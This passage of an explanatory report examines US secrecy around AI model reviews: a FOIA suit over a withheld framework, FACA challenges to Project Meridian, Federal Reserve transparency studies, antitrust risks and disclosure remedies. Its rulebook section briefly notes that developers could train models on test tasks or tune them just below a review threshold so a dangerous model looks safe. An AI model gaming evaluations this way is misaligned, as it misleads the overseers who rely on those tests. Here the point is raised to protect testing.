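The organisation asked for an order requiring the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and produce the records by September 30. In *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues (2026) conceded that such orders are uncommon in FOIA cases but cited several exceptions, including orders to release census records before the count closed and records on warrantless wiretapping in time for congressional hearings. A requester must show a pressing public matter, a significant interest that delay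 would harm, and a link to federal activity.

By the time of the lawsuit, none of the agencies had released anything. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), filed with the court, includes an August 17 reply from the cyber director's office saying it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". The science office had told Protect Democracy to resubmit its request by another route. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security had missed FOIA's ten-day deadline for answering the request for faster handling. According to the complaint, the Bureau of Industry and Security had given Anthropic 90 minutes in June to comply with the directive that took its two models off the market.

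The cyber director's office did have a backlog of 144 requests, according to its quarterly report (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026), although it received only 13 new ones in the quarter and processed 110. But the case turned out to involve very few documents. In September the two sides reached an agreement, according to The Information, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories. On October 30 the agencies withheld all 30 records they had found, a total of 60 pages.

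Bot Mutiny describes the government's list of withheld records, which includes the seven-page framework and a seven-page draft of the June executive order, dated May 24. The government offered the draft as the record covering the scheme's legal authority. If the agencies have nothing else on the subject, they may never have written a separate legal justification. The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model. The earliest is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving companies' customers before finishing the rules for doing so.

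### How strong the exemptions are

Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's reasons by November 6. Earlier cases suggest that some are much stronger than others.

The government claims that the framework is exempt from disclosure, partly because it reflects internal deliberation and communications with the President. The exemption for deliberation is weak if officials already apply the framework, because the Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies cannot use it to hide the rules they follow. Sharing the text with companies also weakens the claim that it is internal. In 2001 the Court refused to treat letters between the Interior Department and Native American tribes as internal, because the tribes were seeking water rights at other people's expense. AI companies also have their own interests, so the marked-up drafts they returned would be hard to describe as internal. As for the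 President's communications, a federal judge in 2013 ordered the release of an unclassified directive on foreign aid that President Obama had signed, because officials had circulated it widely.

National security is a better argument for the government. Judges usually defer to a well-explained claim that information is classified, and officials can, with extra approval, classify a document even after someone has requested it. An unnamed official's remark that the framework was unclassified is not an official release. But the government would still have to explain why it had shown a dangerous document to company employees and say whether all of them had security clearances.

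The agencies say the partner lists come from confidential customer lists. A 2019 Supreme Court decision made it easier for companies to protect commercial information they normally keep private, so this claim may succeed for the names that companies proposed. It is less convincing for the government's own decision to approve or reject those names.

The agencies also cite the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts certain information about cyber threats and defences from FOIA. A rulebook that officials wrote does not obviously belong in either category.

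### Project Meridian

The lawsuit by CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, filed on November 2, 2026, tests FACA instead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian on September 30 to study future battlefields and recommend weapons and technologies. Elon Musk leads it with Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. Emil Michael, who also helps lead the SI Force, oversees the project for the Pentagon.

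The panel met in private on the day of the announcement and again the next day. According to *Pentagon Sued Over Its Project Meridian Advisory Committee* (2026), a Federal News Network article reposted by Rose Covered Glasses, 19 of the 21 members work in the private sector. They include Safra Catz of Oracle, who also sat on the AI commission that EPIC sued. Musk's SpaceX has received more than $8 billion in defence contracts in 2026, and Luckey's company has secured about $25 billion.

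CREW, Public Citizen and POGO allege that the department broke FACA at almost every step. They say it published no charter or notice of the panel's creation, gave no written reason for closing the meetings, and appointed no one to raise the public risks and costs of using AI in war. They also object that Hegseth's memo has no conflict-of-interest rules. POGO asked for a seat for its representative and got no reply.

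The Defense Department reportedly answered that MITRE, a non-profit research contractor that manages the project, applies conflict-of-interest safeguards (The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026)). This addresses the complaint about members' finances, but not the missing charter or the closed meetings. POGO's general counsel, Scott Amey, told Federal News Network that the department was trying to present the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service".

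That defence has some legal support. In 1990 the appeals court in Washington held that FACA did not cover a panel of scientists advising the Food and Drug Administration, because a contractor had chosen and run the panel. Meridian looks different because Hegseth created the panel in a memo that set its task and deadline, and he announced its leaders himself. If hiring a contractor to handle the administration were enough to avoid FACA, any agency could avoid the law that way.

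On November 16 the groups asked the court to halt the panel, preserve its records and stop the Pentagon from relying on its advice, according to POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

### The unresolved status of DOGE

A different set of lawsuits arose from Musk's previous government role in 2025, when he advised President Trump and was the public face of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting effort. Several groups argued that DOGE was an unlawful advisory committee. In DOGE's *Defendants’ Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), government lawyers said the challengers had not shown that what they called DOGE existed or functioned as an advisory committee. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*, they also argued that Musk,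 as a presidential adviser, fell within FACA's exemption for groups made up only of government employees.

A separate CREW lawsuit concerns whether FOIA covers DOGE, which depends on whether DOGE has substantial authority of its own or only advises the President. A judge found in March 2025 that DOGE was probably covered, but in June the Supreme Court told the lower courts to narrow the evidence that CREW could demand. A year later, the administration was asking the justices to take up the evidence dispute again, and CREW was urging them to refuse (Mealey's *Watchdog Group Opposes DOGE, Others' High Court Petition In FOIA Case* (2026)). The petition does not directly raise the question of whether DOGE is an agency, but CREW would struggle to show how much power DOGE had without evidence from inside it.

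The result could affect the SI Force. If it only advises the President, the public may not be able to get its central files until years after he leaves office. If it makes decisions of its own, CREW's argument about DOGE could also apply to it. In either case, people can request records from the agencies where its leaders have their main jobs.

Outsiders may also need records to prove that FACA applies. In November 2025, a judge in a suit over DOGE teams at several departments refused to order quick evidence-gathering on that question, partly because the agencies were still processing FOIA requests that might resolve it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of Interior*).

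### Applying the FACA test to three groups

The General Services Administration's three conditions for an advisory committee lead to different results for the White House meeting of August 4, the SI Force and Project Meridian.

| Condition | August 4 meeting | SI Force | Project Meridian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside members | Company staff attended, but the group had no known fixed membership | None known; all four leaders are federal officials | 19 of 21 |
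| Government control | Officials called and ran the meeting | Yes | Yes, unless MITRE really runs it |
| Consensus advice | None reported | Advice from officials only | Joint findings and recommendations |
| Does FACA apply? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |

Officials presented their framework to top tech companies on August 4, according to Dahlkamp and colleagues. Neither that presentation nor asking each company for its own comments, as officials had done with the draft, creates a committee. A challenger could point out that the June order told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", but to count as a committee, the companies would have needed to act as a group with a say over the final text. Each company could stay out of the voluntary scheme, but that did not give it a veto over what the scheme contains.

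The SI Force deliberates and has a charter, but FACA exempts it if all its members are permanent federal officials. The company representatives who met its leaders on December 3 would count as members only if they had a vote or a veto. The SI Force also commissioned a report on model control and accountability from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, which has outside members and has long operated under FACA. A subcommittee may draft the report in private, but the public should normally be able to watch the council adopt its advice. The 10-person safety board that Trump mentioned in September could also fall under FACA if he appointed people from outside government.

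Meridian comes closest to what Congress had in mind because it has a fixed list of outsiders and a deadline for joint advice. However, it has the least to do with AI companies' safety promises.

### Exemptions written into law

Congress can also let officials close the meetings of a group that FACA would otherwise cover. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to exempt an advisory committee from FACA by announcing its purpose and members in the Federal Register. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas used this power in April 2024 to exempt the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Its 22 members included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Satya Nadella, Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang, as well as academics and civil-rights leaders.

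Despite the exemption, the board's membership was public, and in November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, for using AI safely in critical infrastructure. But outsiders had no right to attend the board's meetings or read its papers, and a lawsuit like EPIC's would almost certainly have failed. The Trump administration ended the board in January 2025.

In June 2026 the Pentagon sought a similar power over documents, proposing to let the Defense Secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", a broad label for sensitive material. EPIC (2026) and other groups urged Congress to reject the plan. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the exemption could cover many unclassified records of how it decides which AI models need review.

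### Court time and policy time

| Case | Time from lawsuit to main result | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Bar association | About three years; challengers lost | The government was still using the ratings |
| Clinton health task force | Four months; sent back for more facts | The task force had disbanded |
| Cheney energy group | Almost four years; challengers lost | The group had reported before anyone sued |
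| AI commission | Two months for the FOIA ruling, eight for open meetings | The final report was still nine months away |
| AI review framework | Two months to a complete refusal; no ruling reported | Six companies had signed the accord, and the SI Force had begun work |
| Project Meridian | No ruling reported after a month | The panel had met at least twice |

The government turned the June order into a framework in 60 days, and the accord's first deadlines came just over nine weeks after its signing. EPIC's case took eight months, which is fast for a FACA case but longer than the entire period from the June order to the December meeting.

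Judges can move faster when they think the timing matters. In May 2026 Judge Beryl Howell gave three departments until July 1 to finish searching for records on the possible use of federal agents at polling stations, and ordered them to start releasing 500 pages a month for each request. The Democratic National Committee had sued only in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Ordered to Fulfill DNC’s Records Inquiry* (2026). At that rate the 60 pages on the AI framework would take about four days, so the delay comes from the dispute over exemptions, not the amount of reading.

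Project Meridian's recommendations are due on January 28, 2027, 87 days after the watchdogs sued. If the judge rules after that, Hegseth will already have read them. A court can still act then, but it can do less. In October 2020 a federal judge found that a Justice Department commission on policing had broken FACA, partly because its members all came from law enforcement. The department published the commission's report that December anyway, with a court-ordered notice about the violation.

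## The case for private meetings, and ways to make them answerable

Lawsuits rarely open a meeting to the public before its decisions take effect, so outsiders mostly depend on what governments choose to disclose. The four main arguments for disclosing little are that people speak more candidly in private, that some of what they discuss would help attackers or a company's competitors, that private talks are faster, and that negotiators can compromise more easily before they have taken a public position.

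### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on candour comes from central banking. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, meets in private about eight times a year. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write minutes, and members believed that no verbatim record survived once the tapes were erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them five years after each meeting, and later did the same for new meetings.

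Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Because the disclosure surprised most members, researchers can compare how they talked when they expected secrecy with how they talked once they knew the public would eventually read every word.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared members' stated views with Greenspan's proposals at meetings between 1989 and 1997 and found that publication made members less willing to disagree. They studied statements as well as votes because members often objected in discussion and then voted with the chairman. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give counts from Meade's data, leaving out 1993. Voting members voiced disagreement 48 times in the 32 meetings before the change and 27 times in the 32 after it,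 while dissenting votes fell from 35 to 13. Easier decisions probably don't explain the drop, since the committee changed interest rates twice as often in the later period.

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) analysed the transcripts with software that sorts words into topics. They followed the 19 members in office in October 1993 for up to four years before and after the change. Because the economy also changed in those years, they compared newer members with veterans, on the theory that newcomers have more of a reputation to build. The table gives their results for the part of each meeting where members debated what to do about interest rates.

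| Measure | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for a member with 20 years' less experience |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +45% | +78% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | No clear change | +3.5% |

Members read out longer statements and questioned each other less, much as Greenspan had feared. But newcomers also seem to have prepared better. In the earlier part of each meeting, which covered the state of the economy, they cited more figures and raised a wider range of topics than veterans did. Hansen and colleagues also measured a member's influence by whether others later took up that member's topics. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 2% to 12% relative to veterans, depending on the method. The researchers concluded that better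 preparation probably outweighed the loss of open disagreement, though they did not claim that interest rate decisions improved.

Meade and Stasavage found less dissent across the committee, but Hansen and colleagues found a clear effect only among newcomers. When Hansen and colleagues applied their comparison of newcomers and veterans to Meade and Stasavage's records of dissent, they found no clear effect.

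A newer study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), examined the quality of decisions at 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. It confirmed that disagreement with the chairman fell, especially among governors. But it estimated that members were more likely to recommend the right policy when they expected publication, because they suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low rates to look expert. Publication improved recommendations in recessions, while secrecy worked better in booms. These estimates come from a model that has to infer which policy was right, so they are weaker evidence than the counts of dissent.

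Some of the debate may have moved out of the formal meetings. Greenspan had predicted that publication would lead to one-on-one talks beforehand, and Swank and colleagues cite a former governor, Laurence Meyer, who described such talks in the late 1990s. The chairman visited governors before meetings, and later the governors debated freely among themselves the day before, without the regional presidents. Calomiris (2020) found that governors cast only four of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013, although they had cast nearly half of all dissents since 1957. Hansen and colleagues got stronger results when they left the governors out, so private talks cannot explain everything they found. Still, a rule that opens only the formal meetings gives an advantage to people who can join the informal ones.

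### How far executives resemble central bankers

Like central bank committee members, executives care about looking competent, and a newcomer to a White House meeting might hesitate to contradict a famous colleague on the record. But committee members are public officials who share a legal mandate and have to keep working together, while an executive answers to shareholders, can decline the next invitation, and usually sits among competitors. A chief executive who would not reveal a model's weaknesses to the public has good commercial reasons not to reveal them to a competitor either, so privacy encourages less candour in these meetings than it does at a central bank.

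Minutes published after a five-year delay would embarrass few people, but they would also come too late to affect any decision about a current model. Five years before the September 2026 accord, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT.

Research on business lobbyists is more relevant here. For *Deliberation behind closed doors*, Naurin interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about invented scenarios and read formerly confidential lobbying letters. He concluded that people overrate how much publicity improves lobbyists' behaviour. But he also found that lobbyists had to adapt their arguments to the norms of the forum even in private, which suggests that companies don't reveal their unguarded views just because a meeting is closed.

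### The other three arguments

Security is the best reason for privacy, but it justifies withholding only particular facts, such as the description of an unrepaired flaw, which can help an attacker. The design of an unreleased product can also help a competitor. Neither risk justifies hiding who attended a meeting or what they agreed to do.

Speed is a better argument for voluntary commitments than for secrecy. Publishing a draft of the 2023 White House pledges for two weeks would have delayed them only slightly, and the European Commission published three drafts of its code of practice in under four months.

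Bargaining theory supports the argument about hardened positions. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, a theoretical paper, models negotiators representing people who are unsure how skilled their negotiator is. When those people can watch, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look capable. With investors watching, an AI executive might likewise refuse a concession that the company could accept. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret, and James Madison reportedly said later that open debates would have prevented any agreement. But the delegates then published their text, and elected state conventions debated it before it took effect.

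An agreement that is easier to reach may also be worse for people who had no part in it. Governments in trade disputes are more likely to settle when they talk privately, but *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, argues that privacy lets them strike deals at other countries' expense. Agranov and Tergiman found something similar in a laboratory experiment, described in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*. Players who had to compete used private messages to make backroom deals, and they divided the money more equally when all messages had to be public. Participants in an experiment have much less at stake than an AI company, but they face a similar temptation to make deals at the expense of people left out of the talks.

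### Capture and the advantage of large firms

Critics of closed-door meetings fear regulatory capture, because officials who hear mostly from companies may come to see a problem as the companies do. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Business lobbies offered privileged access to secretive Council group* counted the outside speakers at a closed working party of EU governments. Under four presidencies between 2018 and 2020, 64% to 75% of the speakers represented a business perspective. Corporate Europe Observatory decided who counted as business, but the imbalance is large.

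Access to officials does not guarantee success. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Contrary to popular opinion, business actors are less successful than citizen groups*, studied 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Citizen groups got what they wanted more often than business did. The researchers suggested this was because many proposals aimed to protect consumers or the environment, which left business defending the status quo. Citizen groups could also read each proposal and organise against it. Outsiders cannot do that with a pledge that officials and companies write in private, so the finding offers little reassurance about closed-door meetings.

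Companies can influence the oversight of an agreement as well as its text. After the September accord, Trump said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Large firms gain most from this kind of access because they can afford staff in Washington and Brussels.

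An unpublished agreement is also hard to enforce through embarrassment, as critics found after the Bletchley summit.

### The antitrust risk

Agreements between competitors may also break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits those that unreasonably restrain trade. A shared method for testing models would probably be lawful, but an agreement to delay products is riskier because customers lose something they would have bought.

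In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). Days later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). Working together on safety does not prove that the companies agreed to slow down, but they will find it harder to show that they did not if they talk in private and keep no record.

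A good motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Officials' knowledge of an agreement does not settle the matter either. In 1940 the Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by arguing that federal employees had tacitly approved it.

Some AI companies want an antitrust exemption for safety talks. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a structure for the talks instead. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation or whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

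The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, allows companies and officials to meet privately but with oversight. Companies that join a voluntary agreement under the act get a defence against antitrust claims. In return, officials supervise the work, participants keep records, and the antitrust authorities monitor what they do. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this arrangement during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. The records protected both the companies and the public.

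### Six remedies

Governments can keep a meeting private and still disclose more about it. The options differ greatly in what they reveal and what they cost.

| Remedy | What it would reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance lists and agendas | Who had access, how often and on what subject | Very little, unless a name or topic would point to a secret flaw |
| Minutes released after a delay | Who argued for what, and what officials conceded | Some candour, and a risk that people move the real discussion elsewhere |
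| Public text with a classified annex | The standard that companies have to meet | Time to divide the text, and a temptation to put too much in the annex |
| A seat for independent experts | Weak arguments and missing subjects, but only to those present | Security clearances, checks for conflicts of interest and some candour |
| Reports to a legislative committee | Secret details, to a few elected people | A risk of leaks, and time to brief members who may lack expertise |
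| An inspector or auditor with access | Whether companies do what they promised | Skilled staff, secure access to models and protection against undue closeness to the company |

The first and third do not record what anyone argued, so the Federal Reserve studies give no reason to withhold them. The European Central Bank has published its board members' diaries since 2016, after a three-month delay. It began doing so after criticism of a 2015 dinner in London, where a board member told an audience that included hedge funds about bond-buying plans hours before the public learned of them. Reporters can use the diaries to see which dinners to ask about, though an entry would not have disclosed the board member's remark.

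Minutes carry a greater risk to candour, and the Bank of England limits it by splitting its interest rate meetings in two. According to Hansen and colleagues, members debate freely on the first day and mostly read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. Officials and AI companies could brainstorm off the record and then state their final positions for the minutes. Eight years would be far too long a delay for them, but publishing the minutes some months after the model in question is released would protect most commercial plans and still inform the next negotiation.

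The US Food and Drug Administration takes advice on new drugs from committees made up mostly of independent scientists. A consumer representative usually has a vote, while the industry's representative does not, and the agency can close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets. An outside expert at a meeting on AI would make it harder for officials and companies to overlook an awkward subject, but one person with no right to speak publicly afterwards could easily become a token presence.

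Legislators can also be told secrets that they lack the expertise to judge. US law requires the President to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed, sometimes by briefing only a few senior members. In 2003, after a secret briefing on NSA surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers. A committee that oversees AI agreements would need technical staff with security clearances to avoid this problem.

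Only the last remedy directly checks conduct. From 2010 Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, paid for a centre in England where engineers with British security clearances examined its products and source code. A board chaired by a senior British official published a yearly report on the centre's work. In 2019 the board reported serious defects in Huawei's engineering and said it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks. It published that conclusion without revealing the code or how to exploit it. Huawei's funding did not prevent an unfavourable report, probably because the British government controlled the oversight, a protection that the auditors under the September accord lack.

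### Which parts of a review rulebook could be public

A government could apply this approach to a rulebook for reviewing AI models, like the framework the White House withheld in August 2026. For each clause, officials would ask whether publication could help someone steal a model, exploit an unrepaired flaw, or make a dangerous model look safe in testing. The clauses below are based on the June order and press accounts of the framework, with a few additions that such a rulebook should contain.

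| Clause | Publish? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority and the office in charge | Yes | Companies need to know whom to ask. Officials can leave out staff names, which might attract targeted phishing |
| Steps, time limits and any right of appeal | Yes | These describe paperwork, and the June order already gives the 30-day limit |
| Types of model and skill covered | Yes, in general terms | A developer has to know whether the rules might apply |
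| Test tasks and answers | No | Developers could train a model on them, and some may amount to hacking instructions |
| Score that triggers a review | Not while in use | A developer could tune a model to fall just below it |
| Security of the government's copy | The required standard only | The location, network layout and log settings would help a thief |
| How officials choose trusted partners | Yes | A company that they reject needs to know why |
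| Names of trusted partners | After public release | Until then, the list identifies other places from which to steal the model |
| Flaws found in a model | After repair | Earlier publication would give attackers a head start |
| Number of reviews and delays | Yes | Totals give away nothing about any one model |

The description of the skills covered is the hardest to write, because it must be specific enough to be useful to companies without exposing the tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has dealt with a similar problem, publishes a rule on the kinds of attack that a power plant must be able to withstand, including vehicle bombs, help from insiders and cyberattacks. It keeps finer details, such as the attackers' assumed numbers and weapons, in restricted documents. Officials writing a rulebook for AI could similarly disclose that they test whether a model can find unknown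 software flaws, write working attacks and move through a network without human help. They would keep the exact tasks in the annex and could publish old ones after replacing them, as exam boards do with past papers.

The case for hiding the score would be stronger if Congress made the review compulsory. While the review is voluntary, a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny doesn't need to tune its model to a secret threshold, because it can choose not to ask for a review.

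Officials who wrote the rulebook should not have the final word on what goes into the annex, since they might use it to hide a mistake or a favour. In the United States, people can already appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel when an agency refuses their request to declassify a document. The panel has often released at least part of what the agency wanted to keep secret.
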